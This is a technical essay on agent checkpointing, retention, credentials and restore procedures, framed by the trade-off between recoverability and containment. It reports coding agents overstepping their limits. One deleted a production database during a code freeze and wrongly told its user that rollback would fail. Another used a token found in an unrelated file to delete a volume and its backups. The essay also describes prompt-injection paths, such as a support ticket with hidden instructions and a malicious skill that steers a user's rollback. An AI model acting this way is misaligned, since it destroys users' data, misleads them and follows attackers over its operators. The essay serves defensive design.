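Recoverability is the ability to return to useful work after a failure without losing much. Containment means limiting how far and for how long a compromised or mistaken agent can do harm. An operator who cared only about recoverability would choose the opposite settings from one who cared only about containment.

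| Choice | For recoverability | For containment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Many, so that the newest is recent | Few, so that there is less to steal |
| Retention window (how long the operator keeps each copy) | Long, so that at least one copy is older than the fault | Short, so that secrets and customer data disappear |
| Credentials | Still working when the agent resumes | Useless as soon as the run ends |
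| Environment | Kept, so that the agent repeats no work | Destroyed, so that an attacker can't stay |

The conflict is real in every row, but it's much smaller in some than in others, which a few calculations make clear.

### How often to save

An agent that rarely saves repeats a lot of work after a crash, and one that saves constantly gets little else done. John Young published a simple way to balance the two in 1974. Suppose a checkpoint takes time *C*, failures happen once every *M* on average, and the agent saves at intervals of *T*. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which adds a share *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when

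*T* = √(2*CM*)

If a checkpoint takes 2 seconds and the agent fails every 4 hours (14,400 seconds), *T* is √57,600, or 240 seconds, so the agent should save every 4 minutes. It then spends about 0.8% of its time saving and another 0.8% repeating lost work. If it crashes only once a day, the best interval is about 10 minutes.

The answer also depends on how fast the checkpoint system is. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, report a median of 0.1 seconds for a system that saves only what has changed. The table applies the formula to that figure and to the times that Dong and colleagues measured for E2B and their own DeltaBox, with a failure every 4 hours:

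| System | Time per checkpoint | Best interval | Copies per day | Time lost to saving and repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 2 s | 4 min | 360 | 1.7% |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 2 min 56 s | 492 | 1.2% |
| Crab | 0.1 s | 54 s | 1,610 | 0.4% |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 18 s | 4,890 | 0.1% |

Faster checkpoints therefore lead to more copies. The formula counts only the agent's time, so keeping a copy in storage for a month adds nothing to the total. It also assumes that the operator notices each failure at once, which is reasonable for a crash, but a malicious package can go unnoticed for days.

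### How long to keep the copies

If a malicious package gets into the sandbox at 1 a.m., every later checkpoint contains it. The shop can return to a clean one only if its retention window is longer than the detection delay, the time between the compromise and its discovery. Suppose detection delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of τ days. The share of compromises that the shop discovers within a window of *R* days is then

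1 − e^(−*R*/τ)

| Average detection delay | Clean copy left with 7 days' retention (168 hourly copies) | Clean copy left with 30 days' retention (720 hourly copies) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 days | 75% | 99.8% |
| 15 days | 37% | 86% |

If a compromise lasts 5 days on average, keeping more than four times as many copies gives the shop another 24 percentage points. The averages are assumptions that an operator would have to replace with figures from its own incidents. The exponential distribution is probably optimistic, because a well-hidden compromise can last far longer than average.

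The shop doesn't need hourly copies for the whole month. *Backups* by Railway, a cloud hosting company, describes three schedules: daily copies kept for 6 days, weekly copies kept for 27 and monthly copies kept for 89. A customer who turns on all three has about a dozen copies. After three months, the oldest is always at least 59 days old, so with an average delay of 5 days a clean copy almost certainly exists. The drawback is that if the shop discovers a compromise after ten days, the newest clean copy may be up to a week older than the compromise, instead of at most an hour older with hourly copies. But the shop has to go back ten days either way, so the extra loss is often tolerable.

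Cutting the number of copies from 720 to a dozen improves containment less than it might seem to. If all the copies are in one store behind one key, a thief who gets in can take them all, and gains little from the 720th copy of the customer list that the first didn't provide. The age of the oldest copy matters more, and here it has risen from 30 days to 89.

A rough cost model shows how long the window should be. Suppose compromises happen λ times a year, having no clean copy costs *H* each time, and every extra day of retention adds *k* a year in storage and risk of theft. The yearly cost is λ*H*e^(−*R*/τ) + *kR*, which is lowest at

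*R* = τ ln(λ*H* / (*k*τ))

With one compromise a year, a loss of $100,000, $200 for each day kept and an average delay of 5 days in noticing the compromise, the best retention window is 23 days and the yearly cost is about $5,600. Doubling the loss to $200,000 adds only three and a half days to the window. Cutting the average delay to one day shortens the window to about 6 days and lowers the yearly cost to about $1,400. These dollar figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Noticing problems sooner lets an operator keep less and still recover, so it is probably a better investment than more storage.

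### What a stolen copy is worth

If the shop's database password never expires, all 720 hourly copies contain a working password. If the harness instead gets a new one-hour credential every hour, only the newest copy can contain one that works. The shop can still return to any of the 720, so short-lived credentials greatly reduce the harm from a theft while barely hindering recovery.

The restored agent needs a fresh credential from an issuer outside the checkpoint. This adds a point of failure, because the agent can't resume if the issuer is down.

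Customer records don't expire the way short-lived credentials do. With those credentials in place, the remaining conflict between recoverability and containment is mostly about stored data and unnoticed corruption.

### Two lost databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service that combines a coding agent with hosting. The agent deleted his production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data manually. Lemkin's own posts, which LatestLY reproduces, say that the agent claimed to have destroyed all versions of the database, but that "the rollback did work". The two accounts agree if "manually" means that Lemkin started the rollback himself.

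Replit's rollback could restore the database because Replit hosted it. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the feature covers code edits, database changes and the conversation with the AI. Lemkin could easily have given up on data he could still recover, because the agent was wrong about its recovery options.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would improve its rollback systems and automatically separate development databases from production ones. Separation is a containment measure because an agent working on a new feature can no longer reach customers' data. Presumably a rollback of the development environment can't restore that data either, so production needs its own way to recover.

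On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database), a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which took a single request and a token it had found in an unrelated file.

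The founder, Jer Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. In both versions, one request with one token removed the live data and every backup the customer could see.

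Accounts of what PocketOS got back differ because they date from different days. When Crane wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping its customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. An early Tom's Hardware article also reported that months of data had gone. On Sunday, two days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed this, and that the restore took 30 minutes once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. None of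 these accounts explains what happened to bookings that people had re-entered by hand in the meantime.

Railway attributes the rescue to "disaster backups", which it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. PocketOS's token couldn't delete those backups, but PocketOS didn't know they existed. Earlier, on 13 April, another customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same kind of request, and asked whether Railway had a copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread ends without a recovery. If the disaster backups covered that volume, Railway may still have had the data when the employee answered.

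An agent checkpoint would have helped with very little of this:

| Loss | Would a checkpoint of the agent undo it? | What could |
|---|---|---|
| Lemkin's database | Yes, because Replit's rollback included the database | |
| PocketOS's production volume | No, it was at Railway | A backup that the agent's token couldn't delete |
| Bookings newer than the last usable backup | No | Payment records, calendars and emails |
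| Customers whom the payment company still billed but the restored database no longer listed | No, since restoring the old database caused it | Matching the two by hand |
| A Saturday when rental companies had no record of who was collecting a car | No | Nothing |

The billing problem is similar to the passing scan on infected files, but larger. PocketOS restored an exact copy of its database, but the payment company's records were three months ahead of it.

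A token with fewer rights might have prevented the incident. Crane had created the token only to manage web addresses, and he complains that every Railway token can do everything. Abdelwahab answers that narrower ones existed, though he admits that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. He lists tokens limited to particular projects or environments, but none limited to one kind of operation. Either kind of limit would contain the agent without making recovery harder.

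Railway has since changed its API to wait 48 hours before carrying out a deletion, as its dashboard already did. The delay helps someone who deletes the wrong database, but it also keeps data that was meant to be deleted. When the shop's teardown deletes the agent's rehearsal database, such a delay would keep the customers' records for two more days, and anyone who could undo the deletion could recover them.

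Delayed deletion also helps only if the customer can restore the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a Railway user describes deleting a development database by mistake. The user reattached the volume to a service before the deletion deadline but still couldn't open the files.

### What faster checkpoints change

DeltaBox is fast because it never copies the whole machine. It saves the agent's files and memory without making the agent wait. For files, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty layer on top, so a rollback only has to switch back to an earlier stack of layers. For memory, it makes a frozen duplicate of the agent's process while the agent is waiting for the model, then writes a lasting copy to disk in the background.

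DeltaBox restores in 1.86 milliseconds from a frozen duplicate and 9.29 from disk, compared with 425 for E2B on the same hardware. Dong and colleagues replayed 12 recorded searches for bug fixes, in which an agent repeatedly tried changes and backed out of them. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time on E2B and between 1% and 2% on DeltaBox.

If a checkpoint takes none of the agent's time, Young's formula implies saving after every action, and memory becomes the limit. Without any cleanup, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can skip the full save after read-only commands, which accounted for 77% of checkpoints in one test, and it deletes checkpoints that the search can no longer return to. Skipping full saves reduces expenses and also helps with containment, since each frozen copy of the process holds whatever secrets were in its memory.

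DeltaBox gives up some isolation for its speed. E2B typically runs each branch of a search in its own virtual machine, while DeltaBox runs all the branches of a task inside one. The branches share an operating system kernel, a network proxy and all files outside the task's code repository, and DeltaBox doesn't checkpoint them. If one branch installs a malicious package that writes to the home folder, a rollback leaves the change in place, where the other branches may read it. This weaker isolation is fine for trying out bug fixes on trusted code. For an agent that reads support tickets from strangers, E2B is probably the better choice, even though it is slower.

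Crab is based on the observation that most of an agent's turns change nothing worth saving. After each turn, it checks from outside the sandbox whether any files or processes have changed, saves only those, and holds back the model's next response until the save is complete. It skipped saving on up to 87% of turns, which at that rate would leave 13 copies after 100 turns. It missed no changes in 2,063 turns that the researchers had labeled by hand.

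Wu, Chang and colleagues then crashed the sandbox once per task, at a random point, in 100 tasks for each of three agents. They replayed recorded model responses so that only the recovery method differed. The table shows how often tasks still ended correctly.

| What the method restores | Claude Code on command-line tasks | iFlow on command-line tasks | SWE-agent on code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
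| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Crab: files and processes as needed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Starting again from scratch also gave the right result every time, but took up to 1.67 times as long as a run without a crash. Saving the full machine after every turn was correct too, but it made some runs 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared one host, because the sandboxes competed for the same disks. Runs with Crab stayed within 1.9% of the crash-free time.

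Crab therefore improves recovery while making fewer copies. But "correct" here means that the task passes its tests after a crash, and a sandbox with hidden malicious code could pass too. Crab could also repeat the shop's refunds. When the harness runs outside the sandbox, Crab logs each command before forwarding it, then resends any command that was unfinished when the sandbox crashed. If that command was the refund script, the first 23 customers would get a second refund unless the provider recognized the repeated keys.

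### Rolling back after an attack

After a crash, the newest checkpoint is the best one to restore, but after an attack it may be the worst, because it is the most likely to contain the attacker's changes. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that rolls back automatically when it diagnoses an attack, and the results show that this approach depends heavily on quick diagnosis.

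SafeHarness saves the files and the agent's memory every three steps. Before each tool call, fixed rules estimate the risk, and a second model judges the unclear cases. If that model concludes that hidden instructions caused the call, the harness blocks it, restores the latest checkpoint and takes away some of the agent's permissions. The agent loses destructive tools first, then network access, then the ability to run programs, and finally all write access. After five consecutive safe steps, it regains one level of permissions.

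The researchers ran 200 tasks, both without an attack and under five kinds of attack, using three types of harness and two modes of the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The share of runs with unsafe behavior was about 38% lower on average than with no protection, and the share of attacks that succeeded was about 42% lower. With the simplest harness and the faster mode, unsafe behavior fell from 51% to 29% of runs.

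Those figures are for SafeHarness as a whole, which also filters incoming text and checks permissions, and the researchers give no separate result for the rollback. There can't have been much to roll back in the simplest harness, where a run lasted at most five steps. All the tools were simulated, and a model judged the outcomes.

Returning to the latest checkpoint works if the attack arrived within the last three steps. One of the five attacks planted a false conversation before the run began, so every checkpoint was taken after the attack. Against this attack, the harness with the most memory still behaved unsafely in about 56% of runs with SafeHarness and 72% to 75% without it.

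Reducing the agent's permissions may be the more useful idea. An operator who suspects an attack usually has to choose between stopping the agent, which ends useful work, and restoring it in full, which risks a repeat. An agent that continues with read-only access can still help find the fault. The permission level has to be stored outside the checkpoint, or the rollback would restore the old permissions. Five safe steps is also a short test, because an attacker who knows the rule can wait.

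### A copy for investigators

After a compromise, the shop will want to know what the malicious package did and which customers it affected. The shop needs a copy from before the compromise to recover, but to investigate it needs one from after, ideally with the malicious program still in memory. If it destroys its sandbox every morning and somebody notices the problem five days later, it won't have the copy it needs to investigate.

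An operator could keep each night's final disk for a while. Under the same assumptions as before, a 30-day window would preserve the right disk in more than 99% of cases, but the operator would then be holding 30 disks that may contain malware and customer records. The harness's log of tool calls is much smaller, and an attacker in the sandbox can't reach it to edit it. For most operators, keeping the log for months and the disks for about a week seems a sensible compromise.

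If the shop discovers the problem while the agent is still running, it has to change its teardown order, because ending the processes erases the memory. It should pause the whole machine, revoke the credentials, save the memory and disk, and only then destroy the sandbox. Saving takes about half a minute for 8 GiB of memory, at E2B's stated rate of 4 seconds per GiB. E2B has to stop the machine before it copies the memory, so the malicious program can't do anything during the copy. An ordinary E2B snapshot wouldn't be enough, because the original sandbox resumes afterwards.

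The saved copy is probably the most dangerous one the shop has. It contains working malware alongside real customer data, and restoring it would restart the malware. The shop should keep it in an account that no agent can reach, encrypt it with its own key, open it only on a machine without network access, and set a date for deleting it.

Recovery tools can get in the way of an investigation. Railway keeps the damaged volume when a customer restores a backup, but it removes all backups newer than the restored one. If the shop restores a ten-day-old backup, it loses the copies that could show when the change first appeared. Railway also restores backups only into the same project and environment, so the shop can't open a suspect copy in a separate, isolated environment.

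Deleting a copy afterwards isn't always possible. According to the documentation for Crabbox (a tool for running code on rented machines, unrelated to Crab), Cloudflare's container snapshots can't be deleted. They expire 30 days after their creation or last restore, so an investigator who restores one on day 29 restarts the 30 days.

### Disposable, long-lived or split

Operators and vendors disagree about what to do with the environment itself, and there are three main positions.

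The most cautious is to treat every environment as disposable. NIST's advice on non-persistence and GitHub's single-use runners both follow this approach. Its great advantage is that it works without detection. The cost is that a crash sends the agent back to the beginning. If failures come at random, once every *M* hours on average, a job that needs *L* hours without interruption takes an average of

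*M*(e^(*L*/*M*) − 1)

hours to finish. With a failure every 4 hours, a one-hour job takes about 1 hour and 8 minutes, so the shop's nightly maintenance would hardly suffer. A 24-hour job would take about 1,610 hours, or 67 days. With a checkpoint every 4 minutes, it would take less than 25 hours. Anyone who wants disposable environments for long jobs therefore has to split the work into short pieces and save the result of each, and those results are a kind of checkpoint.

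Others would keep the machine and checkpoint it. Fly.io, a cloud company that sells long-lived machines with checkpoints, supports this approach, and so do some researchers. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, built StateFork, which lets an agent return to an earlier state of its environment, retry a failed step or try several fixes and keep the best one. In the Crab tests, restoring the conversation and files but not the processes failed in most command-line tasks. Wu, Chang and colleagues also describe a run in which the agent spent 17 of its 52 steps cleaning up after its own mistakes, partly because a program it couldn't stop was occupying a network port. They estimate from the recording, without testing the tool, that a rollback tool would have cut the run from 434 to 307 seconds.

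Long-lived machines are weakest against problems that nobody notices. A compromise lasts until somebody finds it, as in the earlier model, where 184 of 500 tasks started on corrupted state. Checkpoints help only after the operator has worked out which are clean. StateFork returns to the state before the failed step, which may still be compromised by an earlier attack.

The third position is to separate the two by running temporary sandboxes from a persistent control loop. The control loop holds the conversation, the log and the approvals, and starts a new sandbox whenever the agent needs one. Anthropic's hosted agents work roughly like this. Van Dongen argues for a persistent runtime because a checkpoint library stops when its program stops. Something else then has to notice that a run has stopped, identify it and restart it. Restate's product does this automatically.

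Each company recommends what it sells. Fly.io rents the machines that a long-lived agent would run on, and Restate sells the runtime that a lasting control loop would need. Railway ends its article about the PocketOS incident by promoting its own agent and tools, including one with a fixed set of operations that supposedly makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted operation. The DeltaBox and Crab researchers also have an interest in their results, since each team tested its own system. But the problems these companies describe are real, and the Crab results support parts of all three positions.

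Separating the control loop from the sandbox is meant to let the sandbox be as short-lived as containment requires while the control loop keeps a record of everything that recovery requires. This largely resolves the conflict over credentials, which can stay in a vault that no sandbox copy includes, but it resolves the rest of the conflict less well than is sometimes claimed.

The "conversation only" row of the Crab table covers agents that keep their conversation but get a new sandbox, and only 8% to 13% of tasks survived a crash that way. Saving the files too brought code repair to 100%, so a new sandbox is a good solution for that kind of work if the files are kept. But copying the files into the new sandbox also copies any malicious start-up hook in the saved folder. For tasks that depend on running programs, saving the files wasn't enough. The operator has to save the processes too,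 and then the sandbox is no longer disposable.

The control loop's log is also a long-lived copy of the customer details the agent has read and of the support ticket with the hidden instructions. If the shop replaces the sandbox but continues from the same log, the model reads the ticket again. The shop can cut the log back to a point before the ticket only if, as before, somebody discovers the attack while the earlier data is still retained.

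The split is still an improvement, because one text log is far easier to search, filter and guard than 720 copies of a machine. But it also concentrates risk, because an attacker who takes over the control loop gets the approvals and vault access of every run it manages, instead of whatever one sandbox contained.

Automatic restarts can also conflict with containment. Suppose the shop finds the malicious package and destroys the sandbox. A runtime that mistakes this for a crash starts a new sandbox and continues the session within milliseconds, with the ticket still in the log. The shop therefore has to cancel the run in the control loop before destroying the sandbox, and the runtime has to store that cancellation where no later restore can undo it.

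## Rules for keeping and restoring checkpoints

Storing a cancellation where no restore can undo it helps only if the shop also controls who can restore. Many systems give full access through a single credential. An E2B API key gives access to all of the account's snapshots, and a program with an ordinary login to LangGraph's checkpoint database can add, read, change and delete the saved states of every run.

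### Five separate powers

Creating, reading, restoring, copying and deleting a checkpoint can each do a different kind of harm, so an operator should grant them separately.

| Power | Who should hold it | What a compromised agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The harness, on a schedule. The agent may ask for an extra copy | Push older copies out of a store with a size limit |
| Read | The harness, for the current run, and a named investigator for the rest | Recover a password or rejected message that someone removed from its prompt |
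| Restore | A person on duty, with a second person if the agent has acted on outside services since the checkpoint | Use an approval twice, or rerun a random test until it passes |
| Copy | An investigator, or the program that starts parallel sandboxes | Put secrets somewhere that teardown doesn't reach |
| Delete | The program that enforces the retention window, and two people together for anything earlier | Remove the last clean copy, or the evidence |

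Creating checkpoints is nearly harmless, but their number needs a limit. Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project and, as Wu and colleagues note, makes at most one per folder in each turn of the conversation. An agent that edits one file in each of 20 turns therefore pushes out every earlier checkpoint. Checkpoints an agent requests shouldn't count toward the limit on scheduled ones.

The agent shouldn't hold the other four powers over its own history, because the operator needs that history most when the agent has gone wrong. An agent can go wrong without being malicious. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The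 agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and not letting them change their own privileges. Restoring a checkpoint can change an agent's privileges if the saved state includes permissions that someone has since withdrawn.

Anyone who can restore a checkpoint onto a machine they control can also copy it and read everything in it. The shop can keep the powers to restore, copy and read separate only if a recovery service does the restore for people, on a host that the service controls.

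Operators have to roll back after bugs and incidents. A ban on all rollbacks would be simpler, and some security systems for protected programs come close to one, but it would prevent this. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) presents a system for confidential cloud applications that allows a rollback when a policy authorizes it and keeps a full record of each one. Reviewers at a security conference accepted the paper partly because operators need to be able to roll back.

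### A user who rewinds all day

Requiring a colleague to approve each restore is reasonable for an agent that works alone at night. But a developer may rewind a coding agent ten times an hour, and would switch off any rule that required a second person's approval.

The developer can have permission to create, read and restore checkpoints for their own sessions. Most rewinds undo only text and file edits on the developer's machine, and the developer sees the result at once. Some rewinds go back past an external effect, such as a commit the agent pushed to a shared repository. The harness can check the effect log for these. If the log has no entry since the checkpoint, the rewind goes ahead immediately. Otherwise, the harness lists the effects that the rewind will not undo and asks for confirmation.

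Suppose one rewind in 20 goes back past an external effect. A developer who rewinds ten times an hour for eight hours would see four warnings in 80 rewinds, which is probably few enough that they still read them. Rebuilding the model server's cache after every rewind would take about two minutes a day, even if each rebuild took the 1.6 seconds that Zhang and Yang estimated for a very long conversation.

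Even when only the user can run a restore, an attacker can choose the checkpoint. In the Hermes attack, the malicious skill recommended a rollback to the attacker's chosen checkpoint, and the user typed the command. The skill's stated reason was that repairing the files by hand could leave them at different stages. When an agent suggests a rewind, the harness should therefore show the user what will change, for example that the files will return to a version that the passing scan didn't cover.

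Letting agents roll themselves back would save much of the time they spend cleaning up after their own mistakes, and systems such as Planarian and StateFork exist for this purpose. An operator can allow it if the sandbox holds no credentials, the agent has caused no external effect since the checkpoint, and the harness keeps a record of the abandoned attempt. The agent can then undo its mistakes but can't regain an approval or hide a payment. It could still rerun a test with random results until the test passes, so the record should include the number of attempts.

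### A restore procedure in eight steps

Restores after a suspected compromise are rare enough to justify a slower procedure. The procedure starts after the operator has paused the machine, revoked its credentials, saved a copy for investigators and cancelled the run.

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a checkpoint older than the suspected compromise | Bringing the attacker's changes back |
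| 2. Open it without network access | Malware or unfinished actions starting up as soon as the copy does |
| 3. Inspect it | Trusting a copy because of a wrong guess about when the compromise began |
| 4. Issue new credentials | Relying on credentials that the attacker may also have |
| 5. Compare it with the effect log | Repeating actions, or losing track of them |
| 6. Recheck approvals and external facts | Acting on a used approval or outdated information |
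| 7. Rebuild the model server's cache | The model continuing from text that the conversation no longer contains |
| 8. Resume with narrower permissions | A second compromise doing as much harm as the first |

Suppose the shop's agent is several days into a two-week job of moving years of order history to a new database, and the harness saves a checkpoint every hour. On Monday evening, the manager approves 40 refunds. At 12:40 a.m. on Tuesday, the agent reads a support ticket with hidden instructions, and at 1:10 a.m. it follows them and installs a malicious package. The agent issues the refunds at 2 a.m. An employee discovers the package on Sunday morning.

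The 1 a.m. checkpoint doesn't contain the package, but its conversation contains the ticket, so the agent might well install the package again. The shop needs the midnight copy, which is older than both the ticket and the package. Restoring it loses more than five days of work in the sandbox.

A snapshot with memory resumes its programs where they stopped, so the shop has to block the network before it starts the copy. It should also discard any action that the model had requested but the harness had not yet run. *Agent libOS* discards these actions automatically when it forks a run from a checkpoint. Loading a checkpoint like LangGraph's can itself run code, so the shop should check the signature first and then load the copy on a disposable machine without credentials. It can't count on the framework to notice an altered checkpoint. Of the five frameworks Khan tested for *Resume Means Resume*,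 only AutoGen AgentChat rejected tampered state with an error.

**Inspecting.** The shop compares the files with its trusted image and version control, lists start-up hooks, scheduled jobs and packages, and reads the end of the conversation. It also has to check the memory database, because the checkpoint doesn't cover it and the agent may have saved a bad note there at any time since Tuesday.

If the shop didn't know when the compromise began, it could inspect the middle copy of its 30 days of checkpoints, discard the half that can't contain the starting point, and repeat. With 720 hourly copies, this takes about ten inspections. It works only if the compromise leaves a lasting mark that the inspection can detect. An attacker who steals a password and then removes the traces would defeat it.

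**Credentials.** A machine gets new credentials only after the inspection, because an infected machine would pass them to the attacker. When *Agent libOS* forks a run, it checks the original run's current permissions, drops any that are revoked, expired or limited to a certain number of uses, and gives the new run a narrower set. A fork therefore can't bring back a revoked permission.

**The effect log.** The log covers only actions that passed through the harness. The malicious package had the database password and could act without the harness, so the shop also has to look at each service's own records. A comparison might show the following:

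| Change since midnight on Tuesday | In the restored state | In the effect log | In the service's records | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 refunds | Not yet issued | Issued | Paid | Marks them as done |
| Order history copied to the new database | Missing | Copied | Present | Checks it against the old database, then keeps it |
| A message to a supplier | Not yet sent | Started, no result | No record | Has a person ask the supplier |
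| A new administrator account in the production database | Missing | Missing | Present | Removes it and investigates |

The last row is the most urgent, and it wouldn't have shown up in the checkpoint or the log. The second row means that going back to Tuesday loses less, since much of the agent's work is in the new database rather than the sandbox. The shop then adds the corrected facts to the restored conversation so the agent doesn't start copying from the beginning.

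The midnight checkpoint shows the manager's approval as unused, but the issuer's record shows that the agent has used it. The shop should rely on the issuer's record. It can't infer the approval's status from the payments alone. Khan points out that a run can use one approval twice while the effect happens only once, for example because the service ignores the repeat. The approval records are then wrong even though the payment records are correct.

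The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about a similar problem in agents that never restored a checkpoint. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In their example, an attacker compromises one component of a support agent, the agent keeps relying on saved authorizations, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. After a restore, every saved permission is stale in this sense, so the shop should discard them all and check permissions again at each call.

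Steps 5 and 6 change the conversation, so the shop rebuilds the cache after them. Otherwise the model could continue from a session that still includes the ticket.

**Permissions.** The shop removes the ticket from the queue and lets the agent read both databases and write only to the new one. A person sends any refunds for the first few nights. NIST's more general control, CP-12 "Safe mode", has a system restrict its operations when it detects conditions that the organization defined in advance. The shop should keep the agent's restrictions outside the checkpoint, and a person should decide when to lift them.

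All this could easily take most of Sunday. For a job that lasts an hour, a clean start from the trusted image would be quicker and safer than restoring a checkpoint. The shop would still have to compare the effect log with the services' records, recheck approvals and remove the ticket, because those problems are outside the sandbox and a clean start wouldn't fix them.

Operators should also rehearse a restore on a schedule and after each framework upgrade, because an upgrade can change what a restore does. LangGraph users reported two faults that appeared in 1.1 releases, and Khan did not find them in version 1.2.9. However, he found that LangGraph followed an old answer after a fork in all five releases he tested.

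### Records that a rollback can't erase

Several of these steps depend on knowing what the agent did after the checkpoint, but a rollback often removes that part of the transcript. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever information moves between the prompt, session history, persistent memory and outside environment, or from one agent to another. They distinguish eight such transfers: reading a tool's output, assembling the prompt, compacting it, writing a memory, merging memories, acting, rolling back and delegating to another agent.

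Each record identifies who or what acted, the inputs and outputs, how far to trust them, and which checks the harness ran. It also lists the approval that authorized an action and how many times the agent has used that approval. For a rollback, the record links the identifiers of the restored files, transcript and memory to the identifier of the model server's cache.

The records form a hash chain. If *H* is a function that computes a short fingerprint of its input, the fingerprint of record *i* is

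*hᵢ* = *H*(record *i*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

Changing record 50 changes *h*₅₀ and every fingerprint after it, so anyone holding the latest fingerprint can detect the change. The chain alone doesn't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole store and recompute every fingerprint. It also doesn't reveal that someone has cut off the last ten records, because the remaining records form a valid chain. The operator therefore has to sign the records or keep the latest fingerprint somewhere else. Shah and Kathrotia keep the store out of the agent's reach, and they exclude attacks by a compromised harness or by an operator who can rewrite the store.

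Their test of 240 simulated runs included six kinds of fault: an old cache left after a rollback, hidden instructions with a forged source, a user's constraint lost in compaction, a memory stripped of the limits on its use, an approval replayed after a rollback, and a sub-agent exceeding its permissions. Each kind appeared in 20 runs, and the remaining 120 runs were clean. For comparison, they used a tool-call log and standard traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, which is widely used to record what software does.

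| What the harness recorded | Faults detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard traces flagged so many clean runs because they don't record approvals, so a legitimate privileged action looks like an unauthorized one. At that rate, a company with 300 agents that each complete one clean run a night would get 105 false alarms every morning. The transfer records raised no false alarms in 120 clean runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or seven or eight alarms a morning for the same company.

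The fixed checks missed ten faults, all constraints that a summary had lost by rewording them. Adding a model to compare the texts cut the misses to two. Approval counts and cache identifiers matter most after a restore. When Shah and Kathrotia removed these fields from the records, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 65.0%.

The fixed checks add very little time or storage. Over 20,000 calls, the median time was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfer types and 81.6 microseconds for compaction, and the average record was 524 bytes. A run with 1,000 transfers would add a few hundredths of a second and about half a megabyte. The checks that use a model need an extra model call, and their overhead on real failures is unknown.

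Shah and Kathrotia chose which faults to plant, and most of those faults happened in places the other two logs don't cover. This probably raised their own log's score and lowered the other two. Their choice doesn't affect the timings or the basic argument that nobody can spot a replayed approval from a log that doesn't count how often the agent used the approval.

The records also cover only what passes through the harness, so they would not have shown the package creating an administrator account in the shop's database.

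### What official rules cover

Most of these duties have counterparts in older rules about backups. The NIST catalogue that contains SI-14 also has two relevant controls. US federal agencies apply them to their systems, and other organizations can adopt them voluntarily. Under CP-9, "System Backup", an organization makes regular backups and protects their confidentiality, integrity and availability. Optional additions include encrypting backups, storing critical copies at a separate site, testing restores on a sample, and requiring two qualified people to delete a backup. Separate storage and two-person deletion would both have helped PocketOS.

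CP-10, "System Recovery and Reconstitution", covers the return "to a known state" after a disruption, compromise or failure. Under one addition to the control, organizations restore from integrity-protected copies of a known, operational state. This doesn't guarantee a clean checkpoint for an agent, because a sandbox with hidden malware can still work normally and its checkpoint can have a valid signature. NIST also expects the organization to assess the restored system, restart monitoring and, if required, authorize the system again. These tasks roughly correspond to steps 3, 4 and 8.

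The May 2026 guidance on agents is more general. The six agencies recommend versioning and rollback, so that an operator can return an agent to "known-good" behavior, and tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent. Their advice on resilience doesn't cover who may start a rollback or what happens to credentials and approvals. TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* quotes their main advice, which is to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. That is sensible, but it doesn't help an operator when reversibility and containment conflict. The agencies also want organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the shop's agent.

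The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* to its technical standard calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning to restore "the last known safe state". Its *Decommission* page covers shutting down an agent's processes, data and memory, and removing or repurposing the tools and logs unique to that agent. An agency that removes the logs too early may destroy the evidence it needs to identify which state was safe.

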